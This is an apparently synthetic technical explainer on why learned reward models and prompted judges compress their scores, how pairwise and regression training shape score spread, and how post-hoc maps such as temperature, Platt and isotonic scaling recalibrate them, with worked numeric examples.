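# Post-hoc calibration and spread-encouraging losses for learned reward models

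## What a reward model's score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how highly people would judge that response. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train the original ChatGPT. Developers collect human judgements of a language model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score higher. They use a reward model instead of human annotators at this last step because it requires far more judgements than people could supply. The policy is the language model that developers adjust, or whose outputs they select, using these scores.

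A prompted judge also scores outputs, but it is a general language model asked to grade them without being trained for that task. It usually answers with a digit on a stated scale, whereas a reward model's score may have no fixed scale, so a finding about one kind of scorer may not hold for the other.

Reward models often give scores in a narrower range than people do, so an excellent response may score barely higher than a decent one. This is called score compression. Post-hoc calibration tries to fix it by fitting a correction to the trained model's scores, without changing the model. Spread-encouraging losses change the training so that scores come out further apart. Whether either method helps depends on what a score means, which depends on how the model learned to give it and how people use it.

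### Learning from pairs and learning from ratings

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has picked the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i and beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). We can write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), so that r_i can be any real number. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r_i) then turns the probability into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

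Developers then take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number r, and train the whole on many pairs to minimise

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where x is the prompt, y_c the response that the annotator chose and y_r the one that the annotator rejected. The difference inside the sigmoid is the score gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer y_c, and costs 0.69. A gap of 1 means 73% and costs 0.31; a gap of 3 means 95% and costs 0.05. If the model has the pair the wrong way round by 1, the cost is 1.31.

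The other common method is regression. Annotators rate each response on its own, say from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared the two methods fairly by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same responses. The best models of each type had nearly the same accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The regression model reached 93.0%, and the pairwise model, which was trained from scratch and gave more weight to pairs with a strong preference, reached 92.7%.

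The regression and pairwise models produced scores in very different ranges. Regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful response. The team's strongest pairwise model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a score of −5 from such a model has no meaning on its own. However, pairwise comparisons capture preferences that ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

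### The constant that the pairwise loss cannot fix

Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to one prompt,

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + c(x) − r(x, y_r) − c(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 2 and 1 fit a pair exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. The loss therefore doesn't fix the level of the scores. More data of the same kind does not help, since every pair comes from a single prompt, and the constant added to the scores may differ from one prompt to the next. The loss does constrain the size of the gap, because a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, which can be tested against the data.

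A squared-error loss fixes the level of a reward model's scores, which a pairwise loss leaves free. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the squared-error loss for the responses to one prompt into two terms. The first is the error in how the responses differ from each other, and the second is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. The paper compares small reward models trained with both terms to models trained with only the first, which doesn't fix the level. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with only the first term ordered responses within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%. But when the responses to all prompts were pooled and the top 30% by score were kept, the responses these models selected had human ratings 0.118 points lower, on the 0-to-4 scale, than those selected by the models trained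 with both terms.

The level of a pairwise model's scores can hold some useful information about which prompts have good responses, even though the pairwise loss does not directly train for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six finished reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change the ranking of responses within a prompt, yet ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

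### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model's scores is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores matter only for determining which response ranks first.

A developer building a training set may instead filter by a fixed threshold, keeping every response that scores above it, whatever the prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression models for this, since a threshold on a pairwise model's score has no stable meaning. With pairwise models, they would filter only by relative score among responses to the same prompt. Fixed thresholds are also common with prompted judges. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, averages a judge's grades for several qualities and sets the threshold at 0.7 in its example configuration. It keeps a preference pair only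 if the chosen response clears the threshold and the rejected one falls below it.

People also average scores, for instance to compare two policies over a set of prompts, and add scores from several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that in such a sum, several mildly good scores can mask a critically low score on one quality.

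The most demanding use is policy training. The usual objective, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, write out in full, is to maximise the policy's average reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the two distributions over responses have drifted apart. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

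π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ).

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response outscores another by d, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(d/β), so the size of the gap matters, not just which one scores higher. Rescaling cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores.

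### Five responses, five scorers

These uses call for different virtues in a score, and each virtue has its own measure.

A reward model's scores are calibrated if the items given a particular score have that same score on average from humans. Predicted probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. A pairwise reward model can imply calibrated probabilities for pairs even if its raw scores have no relation to any human scale. Spread is how widely the scores vary, usually measured by their standard deviation. Rank agreement is how well the model's order matches the human order. It can be measured by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs the model puts in the right order, or by Spearman correlation, the correlation between the model's ranks and the human ranks. Discrimination at the extremes is the ability to identify and order the items at the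 top and bottom of the human scale, and it has no single standard measure.

Expected calibration error measures miscalibration as one number. To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference in each bin between the average predicted probability and how often the event happened, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its size. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, imagines a spam filter that gives 500 emails a 95% chance of being spam, of which 400 are, and another 500 a 5% chance, of which 200 are. The two bins are off by 0.15 and 0.35, so the error is 0.25.

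Suppose people rate five responses to one prompt, A to E, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Five invented scorers also rate them. In the table, calibration error uses one bin per distinct score, and a tied pair counts as wrong.

| Scorer | Scores for A, B, C, D, E | Standard deviation | Calibration error | Pairs in order | Spearman | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | E |
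| Flat | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 | undefined | all tied |
| Tied ends | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 4.5 | 1.34 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0.95 | D and E tied |
| Swapped middle | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | E |
| Swapped top | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | D |

The human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.41. The squeezed scorer has a tenth of that and the worst calibration in the table, but it ranks the responses perfectly. The flat scorer is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every response the same score. The tied-ends scorer is calibrated and its scores are nearly as spread out as the human ratings, but it gives the same score to the best and second-best responses, and to the worst and second-worst.

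The last two rows show most clearly how scorers can differ at the extremes. The two scorers have the same standard deviation, calibration error, pairwise accuracy and Spearman correlation, but only one picks the best response. Anyone who reports only these four summary statistics would call the scorers equally good.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters who use the same ordered categories. It equals 1 minus the ratio of their average squared disagreement to the average squared disagreement expected if their scores were paired at random. Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because disagreements are squared, a miss by four categories counts sixteen times as much as a miss by one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used it to check their annotators, who agreed at 0.489 on the raw preferences and at 0.878 after the team had removed outlying annotations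 and unclear pairs. Unlike Spearman correlation, kappa depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. The squeezed scorer's numbers are in exactly the right order, but they all become 3 when rounded to whole grades, so the rounded scores have a kappa of 0 with the human ratings.

### Maps that keep the order

The squeezed scorer is easy to repair. Applying g(r) = 3 + 10(r − 3) to its scores turns them into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The calibration error falls from 1.08 to 0, and the spread matches the human one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't change, because g preserves the order of the scores.

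Let g be a strictly increasing function, meaning that a > b implies g(a) > g(b). Applying g to every score cannot change pairwise accuracy, Spearman correlation or the choice among several responses.

A strictly increasing function g preserves the order of any two scores, including ties. Pairwise accuracy therefore stays the same, because it depends only on these comparisons. An item's rank depends only on how many items it scores higher than and how many it ties with, so all ranks stay the same. Spearman correlation is computed from ranks alone, so it doesn't change either, and the highest-scored response remains the highest.

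The same argument applies to the top 30% of a pool drawn from many prompts, as long as a single g is applied to the whole pool. A map that varies with the prompt can preserve the order within each prompt but change the order across the pool, as happened when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages. The map must also be strictly monotone, because a map that is only monotone never reverses two items but can tie them, and a tie can lose a correct ordering.

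A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot put E above D for the swapped-top scorer. A monotone map that allows ties could give both responses 4.5, which would reduce the calibration error to 0 but would not help identify the best response.

Such a map does affect other uses of the score, such as applying a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the squeezed scorer passes no responses before the repair and two after it. If the threshold is put through the same map, the same responses pass as before, so the map matters only when the threshold stays fixed. Even without a map, a fixed threshold transfers poorly between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. For five of their six models, the same thresholds kept 46 to 60% of the responses in a related dataset.

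A strictly increasing transformation of the scores can reverse which of two policies has the higher average. Suppose one policy scores 3 and 3 on two prompts and another scores 1 and 4.5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. Squaring is strictly increasing for positive numbers, but after all the scores are squared, the second policy has the higher mean, 10.6 against 9.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with summed rewards. One response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two qualities. Another has a 99% chance on one quality and only 45% on the other. The sums of their Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so training would favour neither. Replacing each score with the log of its winning probability is a strictly increasing map, so it preserves each reward model's own ranking,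 but it can change the ranking by total score. After this change, training with β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider training a policy on a single reward, and compare two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the relative odds of the slightly better response by 10, while training on the log-probability of beating the reference multiplies them by 1.01. Doubling every reward gives the same optimal policy as halving β, so stretching scores has a similar effect to loosening the restraint on the policy.

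Curved maps also make the optimal policy depend on the constant that the pairwise loss left free for each prompt. Adding this constant to raw scores doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding it before a curved map changes which part of the curve the prompt's responses fall on. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues applied their curve without first subtracting a reference score for each prompt, the trained policy did worse than with no transformation.

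Balashankar and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing a response's raw score with the fraction of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. They call this a "calibrated reward", but it is not calibration in the sense above because it uses no human scores. Because it depends only on comparisons within a prompt, adding a constant to the raw scores or applying any strictly increasing function to them does not change it.

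## Why scores bunch together and what is lost at the ends

A reward model trained by regression produces a narrow range of scores even when training goes right. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between two responses that people rated 5 and 3. Scoring both 5 gives squared errors of 0 and 4, an average of 2. Scoring both 4 gives a squared error of 1 for each. The average rating minimizes squared error, and it is never more extreme than the ratings it combines.

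### The shrinkage identity

Let Y be the human rating and m the mean human rating of all the items that look the same to the model. No other score has a lower expected squared error, so a perfectly trained regression model would output m. The remainder, Y − m, averages zero at every value of m and is therefore uncorrelated with m. It follows that Cov(m, Y) = Var(m), so the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings is

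ρ = Cov(m, Y) / ( SD(m) · SD(Y) ) = SD(m) / SD(Y).

The standard deviation of the scores m is SD(m) = ρ · SD(Y), where ρ is their correlation with the human ratings Y. If ρ is 0.6, the scores have 60% of the human spread. More training data widens the spread of the scores only if it also raises ρ.

Reducing the standard deviation of scores by 40% removes far more than 40% of the scores at the ends. If human ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a rating above 4.5, which we can call excellent, is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.7% of responses receive one. If the model's scores are also normal with mean 3 but have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 0.6% of responses score above it, roughly a tenth as many.

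These scores are still calibrated, since the responses the model scores 4 have an average human rating of 4. The bias appears only when we group responses by human rating. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) shows that in linear regression, items with true value y get an average prediction of μ + R²(y − μ), where μ is the overall mean and R² is the squared correlation, here 0.36. Responses people rate 5 therefore get 3.72 on average, and responses people rate 1 get 2.28. Any map that gives such a model's scores the same spread as the human ratings must lose some calibration.

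Lee and Chen also show that the shrinkage carries over into later comparisons. They focus on uses such as brain-age estimates, but the same algebra applies when comparing two policies by average reward. If one policy's responses are truly better by 0.5 points, and the choice of policy affects the scores only through quality, the average scores will differ by only 0.18.

The correlation is below 1 partly because a model must predict quality from noisy input features. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), written for astronomers, shows that when a feature's noise variance equals its signal variance, its coefficient is halved, which pulls predictions towards the mean. If the features are independent and equally strong, the number of features does not change this effect.

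### Rare extremes, coarse grades and averaged raters

The conditional mean also depends on how common each rating is in the training data. If an item looks equally typical of a true 0 and a true 1, the best score for it is 0.5 when the data hold equal numbers of each, but 10/11, or about 0.91, when they hold ten 1s for every 0. Real datasets can have such imbalances. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used 63,351 clock drawings by older Americans, which human raters had scored from 0 to 5 as a test for cognitive impairment. About a fifth of the images went into the test set, and only 97 of those had a score of 0.

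Sometimes many of the outputs are at the top end of the scale. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators marked no errors in between 19% and 63% of the machine translations in recent datasets. These translations all get the same score, so a model trained on those scores has no evidence about which one is best.

Coarse grades cause ties in the model's scores too, especially for prompted judges. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to write a score from 1 to 5 for each generated video. In 182 of 240 pairs, both videos got the same score. The team then calculated the expected score from the model's probabilities for the five digits. This separated 239 of the 240 pairs and put 79.5% of them in the right order, although the standard deviation rose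 only from 0.203 to 0.258. Much of the ordering was in the probabilities but was lost when the model wrote a single digit.

Averaging ratings from several people narrows the spread of the human scores themselves. If a single rating has one unit of variance from quality and one from rater noise, its standard deviation is 1.41. The mean of four such ratings has a standard deviation of 1.12. A response also averages 5 only if every rater gives it the top score of 5. If each of three raters independently gives it a 5 with 70% probability and a 4 otherwise, it averages 5 only 34% of the time. A model that matches averaged ratings will therefore look compressed when compared with individual ratings.

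### Why pairwise scores can be too narrow or too wide

A pairwise model estimates probabilities, so its scores shrink for different reasons. If annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, the expected Bradley-Terry loss at a score gap of d is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The derivative of the expected pairwise loss with respect to the reward gap d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when d = log( p / (1 − p) ), the log-odds of the preference. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent the true rewards, this gap equals the difference in true reward, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows, so ideal pairwise training does not shrink reward differences.

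Real training falls short of this ideal when the model cannot tell pairs apart. Suppose that in a group of similar-looking pairs, half have a 99% preference and half have 60%. The model can only learn the average, 79.5%, which gives a score gap of 1.36. The true gaps are 4.60 and 0.41, which average 2.50.

Wrong labels impose a firmer limit. Suppose a tenth of labels are flipped at random, however clear the preference. Annotators who would always prefer A now appear to prefer it 90% of the time, and the best gap is log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, about 2.2. Clear preferences lose the most:

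| True gap | True preference | Preference after flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

The limit applies to pairs that annotators compare directly. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, two gaps of 2.2 can add up to a gap of 4.4 between A and C.

The fitted gap has a ceiling only if annotators make careless mistakes on obvious pairs. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated teachers whose answers flip with a fixed probability, which produces a ceiling like the one above. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead simulates annotators who mostly confuse responses of similar quality. They label a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the size of the true gap and β is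 the annotator's reliability, so the fitted gap is βΔr, which has no ceiling. Human annotators probably make both kinds of mistake.

Developers can allow for such slips in the loss. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those answers would be right by luck, so the predicted preference becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05 and never exceeds 95%. A model fitted this way can give a clear pair a large score gap without predicting that annotators never err.

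Combining annotators by majority vote widens the gaps between scores, whereas averaging their ratings narrows them. If each of nine annotators prefers A with probability 0.7, the majority prefers A 90% of the time. Training on single votes gives a gap of 0.85, and training on the majority's choice gives 2.21. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes using the share of votes as a soft label, which preserves the 70%.

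The gap can also grow without limit. If a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores minimises it. The loss on a pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Statisticians knew of this problem long before reward models. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for analysing comparison data in which some estimated probabilities reach 0 or 1.

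Many responses in reward-model data appear in only one pair, with one label, and a large network may be able to memorise the labels, including the flipped ones. The log 9 limit holds only if the model cannot do this. If it can, only the length of training and any penalty on large weights keep the scores finite. A pairwise model's spread may therefore be too narrow or too wide, and the size of the spread alone is poor evidence of how well the model discriminates.

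### Compression in video and translation scores

Tang and colleagues compared six trained video reward models with human ratings on ten aspects of video quality. Five models' scores fell in a narrow range or were clearly shifted away from the human ratings. The correlations below are averages over the ten aspects.

| Model | Where its scores fall | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore-v1.1 | Mostly low | −0.03 | 0.13 |
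| VideoReward | Mostly low | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| UnifiedReward | Several narrow peaks | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| VisionReward | Many near the top | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| VideoScore2 | Many near the top | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Q-Scorer | Fairly broad | 0.47 | 0.35 |

With correlations this low, we should expect some compression. A calibrated regression model with a correlation of 0.47 would have less than half the human spread. But shrinkage pulls scores towards the human mean, so it does not explain why some models' scores cluster near the bottom of the scale and others' near the top. Part of this pattern may come from the plots, for which Tang and colleagues remapped the models' different native ranges to 1–5.

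Q-Scorer's scores have the widest spread and the highest Pearson correlation, but VideoScore2 and VideoReward both rank the videos better. Spread and rank agreement are also only loosely related in prompted judges. When Tang and colleagues gave Qwen a written rubric and again read the digit probabilities, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.258 to 0.471, but its pairwise accuracy fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on about a thousand videos, a rubric reduced the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.16 and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.56.

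Trained translation metrics, which do much the same job as reward models, can miss severe failures. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested several on translations of the ancient physician Galen. Human evaluators scored two catastrophically translated passages 56.7 points below the others on average. Scores from COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, dropped by only 4.8%, so a user who relied on it would hardly have noticed the failures. The sample is small, however, and Galen's Greek is probably far from anything in COMET's training data.

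### Clock drawings at both ends of the scale

The clearest evidence about the ends of the scale comes from a study of prompted judges. Zhang and colleagues took 100 clock drawings at each score from 1 to 5, plus the 97 with a score of 0. They compared several general models, which scored the drawings from a written rubric, with vision models trained on the task. The best of each kind were about equal on one common measure, the share of scores within one point of the human score, with GPT-5 at 92% and the best trained model at 91%.

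GPT-5's errors were concentrated at the ends. It gave 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0 a score of 1, and 60 of the 100 with a true score of 5 a score of 4. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of its scores, against 25.6% for the trained model. This difference barely showed in summary figures such as the slope of predicted on true scores, which was only 0.049 lower for GPT-5 than for the trained model (95% interval for the difference: 0.002 to 0.096).

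Other general models did worse at the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 best drawings. GPT-5.4 had a larger average error than the earlier GPT-5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern of errors on a separate set of Thai drawings.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. Adding 30 scored examples, five per level, raised its accuracy on true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on true 0s only from 35% to 41%. They also removed the medical wording, suspecting it might make the model cautious, but accuracy on true 5s fell to 5%. They suggest that training on human preferences may have taught these models people's reluctance to give extreme ratings, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. They also didn't tell GPT-5 that the test set held equal numbers of drawings at each level. If true 0s are as rare as they were in the full data, 1 is a sensible guess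 for a doubtful drawing.

### Finding and ordering the extremes

Measuring performance at the ends takes at least three numbers. Recall is the share of truly extreme items that the scorer flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly extreme. The third measures how well the scorer orders items within the top or bottom slice.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold. In the normal example above, with a correlation of 0.6, a threshold of 4.5 on the model's scores flags 0.6% of responses. About 59% of those are truly excellent, but this is only 5.5% of all excellent responses. Flagging the top 6.7% by score instead gives 34% for both precision and recall. A strictly increasing map of the scores can turn the first result into the second, but it can't raise recall above 34% while flagging only 6.7%, because it keeps the responses in the same order.

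On the clock drawings, GPT-5's scores failed differently at the two ends. It gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 true 0s and to only two of the true 1s, so its 0s were few but mostly right. Flagging every drawing it scored 0 or 1 raises recall of true 0s from 35% to 94%, but also includes many true 1s. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 true 5s and to 26 of the 100 true 4s, so at most 46% of its 5s were correct. No monotone map of its scores can fix this, because the drawings it scored highest included more true 4s than true 5s.

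Agrawal and colleagues measured the precision and recall of translation metrics at identifying translations with no errors, counting a score of at least 99% of the maximum as a prediction of no errors. Nine of the fifteen metrics never gave flawless translations such a high score. They may still be better at ranking translations, which recall at that threshold does not measure. Among the rest, xCOMET-XL and MetricX had higher precision, while MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM had higher recall. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, had the best balance of the two, but it often found no errors in GPT-4's own translations when human annotators did.

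*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, measures ordering at the top by how often a model scores the preferred response above all three rejected ones. A model that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, would do this only 73% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) checks good and poor responses separately, using language models that grade against written criteria. On pairs from the stronger source, the grades agreed with a reference judge only 40 to 49% of the time, depending on how the criteria were written.

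*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that trained reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but that scores for incorrect answers often had larger variance. Some of the highest scores may therefore belong to wrong answers, and stretching the scale would not change their ranking.

### Why correlation falls in a narrow slice

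If we measure ordering at the top by recomputing the correlation on only the best items, it nearly always drops, even if the scorer is as accurate there as anywhere else. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Suppose a model's score is a straight-line function of the human rating plus noise of constant size. In units where the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.6 means that the human rating contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 and the noise 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Now keep only items whose human ratings have a fraction k of the original spread. The noise stays the same, so the correlation becomes

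0.6k / √(0.36k² + 0.64).

With the same scorer, halving the spread of human scores (k = 0.5) gives a correlation of 0.35. For the top 6.7% of a normal distribution, k is about 0.39 and the correlation is 0.28.

Agrawal and colleagues observed such a fall when they compared different German translations of the same English source text. COMET's average Spearman correlation with human scores fell from 0.461 over all translations of a text to 0.202 when all of them were of high quality. GEMBA-MQM's fell from 0.462 to 0.368. Under the formula above, range restriction alone would explain COMET's fall if the human spread shrank to about 40% of its original size, and GEMBA-MQM's if it shrank to 76%. Both metrics scored the same translations, so range restriction alone cannot explain both falls. The calculation is rough, because these are rank correlations with many ties, but it suggests that GEMBA-MQM,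 a prompted judge, separated good translations better than COMET, a trained metric. Because the human spread differs between slices, comparing scorers on the same slice is safer than comparing one scorer across slices.

The same effect complicates studies of prompted judges. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 human experts both gave nearly every answer top marks for actionability, and their scores were not significantly correlated. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, found that Gemini discriminated poorly between the 246 articles it graded, but all of them came from three top journals and may have differed little in quality. Sampling can also raise the correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026)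 reports a correlation of 0.78 between judges and people on one trait when the sample was chosen to cover low, middle and high scores, and 0.63 when the judges' scores came from all the samples.

One study found that a judge model agreed with human ratings more closely among the conversations it scored highest than overall, which is not what we would expect from range restriction. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 64 emotional-support conversations and compared its scores with the human supporters' ratings of their own relevance. The Spearman correlation was about 0.40 overall and 0.62 in the highest-scored group. In the lowest-scored group, the confidence interval included zero.

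This is weak evidence that prompted judges are better at the top. If the 64 conversations split evenly into four groups, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.85, which easily includes the overall figure. The supporters were also rating themselves, mostly with 4s and 5s. Huang and colleagues report that Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is more conservative when many ratings are tied, was only 0.15 for the whole set.

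## Recalibrating with a single map of the score

A developer with a finished reward model and some human ratings can replace every score r with g(r), using one function g for all responses. The developer fits g on a set of rated items called the anchor set. A strictly increasing g leaves every ranking unchanged, so it changes only what the numbers mean and how far apart they are. Some methods aim for calibrated scores and others for scores as spread out as human ratings, but no single map achieves both when the model is imperfect.

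### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a pairwise reward model's probabilities by dividing every score gap d by a constant T, which changes the predicted preference from σ(d) to σ(d/T). T is the value that gives the lowest average pairwise loss on held-out pairs. Suppose the model predicts 95% for pairs with a gap of 3, but people agree with it on only 82% of them. With T = 2, the gap becomes 1.5 and the prediction falls to 82%.

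Temperature scaling needs only a small number of ordinary preference labels, because it fits a single number, T. Roitman cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from a new domain were enough to recover most of a model's calibration. Dividing the scores by T creates no ties, but it also divides their spread by T. An overconfident model needs a T above 1, so temperature scaling narrows the spread of its scores.

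A single T cannot correct every pattern of error. With a tenth of the labels flipped at random, as in the earlier example, true gaps of 1 and 5 look like gaps of 0.78 and 2.14. A model that had learned the true gaps would need a T of about 1.3 at a gap of 1 and 2.3 at a gap of 5. Any value in between leaves it underconfident about close pairs and overconfident about clear ones.

Platt scaling adds a shift, making the probability σ(ar + b). It suits labels on single responses, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Logistic regression on the anchors gives a and b. On pairs, the shift must be zero because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap, and the two probabilities must add up to one. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling.

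Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapt Platt scaling to ratings. They rescale the human ratings to lie between 0 and 1, fit the curve and stretch its output back to the original scale. On a 1-to-5 scale this gives

g(r) = 1 + 4σ(ar + b).

When a is positive, the curve creates no ties, but it flattens at both ends. Increasing ar + b from 0 to 1 raises the corrected score from 3.00 to 3.92, while increasing it from 2 to 3 raises the score only from 4.52 to 4.81. Rounding to whole grades would tie responses with those last two scores at 5.

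### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on the anchors, without assuming a particular curve. To find this function, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the anchors by model score and starts with each anchor's human rating. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease.

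| Anchor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Human rating | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pool B and C | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Pool E and F | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pool D, E and F | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Pooling E and F gives 3.5, which is lower than D's 4, so the pool must also include D. The average of 4, 5 and 2 is 3.67. Every corrected score is the average human rating of the anchors that received it, so the map is perfectly calibrated on the anchors. The standard deviation of the corrected scores is 0.97, compared with 0.34 for the raw scores and 1.34 for the human ratings.

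The ties have a mixed effect on rank agreement. Of the 14 pairs with different human ratings, the raw scores order 10 correctly and the corrected scores 9, if a tie counts as wrong. Spearman correlation still rises from 0.46 to 0.70, because pooling turned three wrong orderings into ties but only one correct ordering, that of D and E, the two best items. This gain was measured on the same six items that determined the map, so new items may not show it.

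Isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling, as Roitman notes, because it can fit noise more easily. The fit is least reliable at the ends of the score range. The top step may rest on a few anchors, and there are no data above the highest anchor. A common choice is to hold the last value constant there, so every response that scores higher gets the same calibrated value.

### Fitting a line or copying the human distribution

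The remaining methods are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose human ratings and the model's scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.62. A raw score of 4.44 is two standard deviations above the model's mean.

Linear regression fits the line with the lowest squared error on the anchors. Its slope is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, here 0.6 × 1/0.62 = 0.97, so

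g(r) = 3 + 0.97(r − 3.2).

A raw 4.44 becomes 4.2. Because the slope is positive, the correction creates no ties. The corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, slightly less than before. Regression mostly shifts the scores down by 0.2. It doesn't widen them, even though they look badly compressed, because a model with this correlation should have narrow scores.

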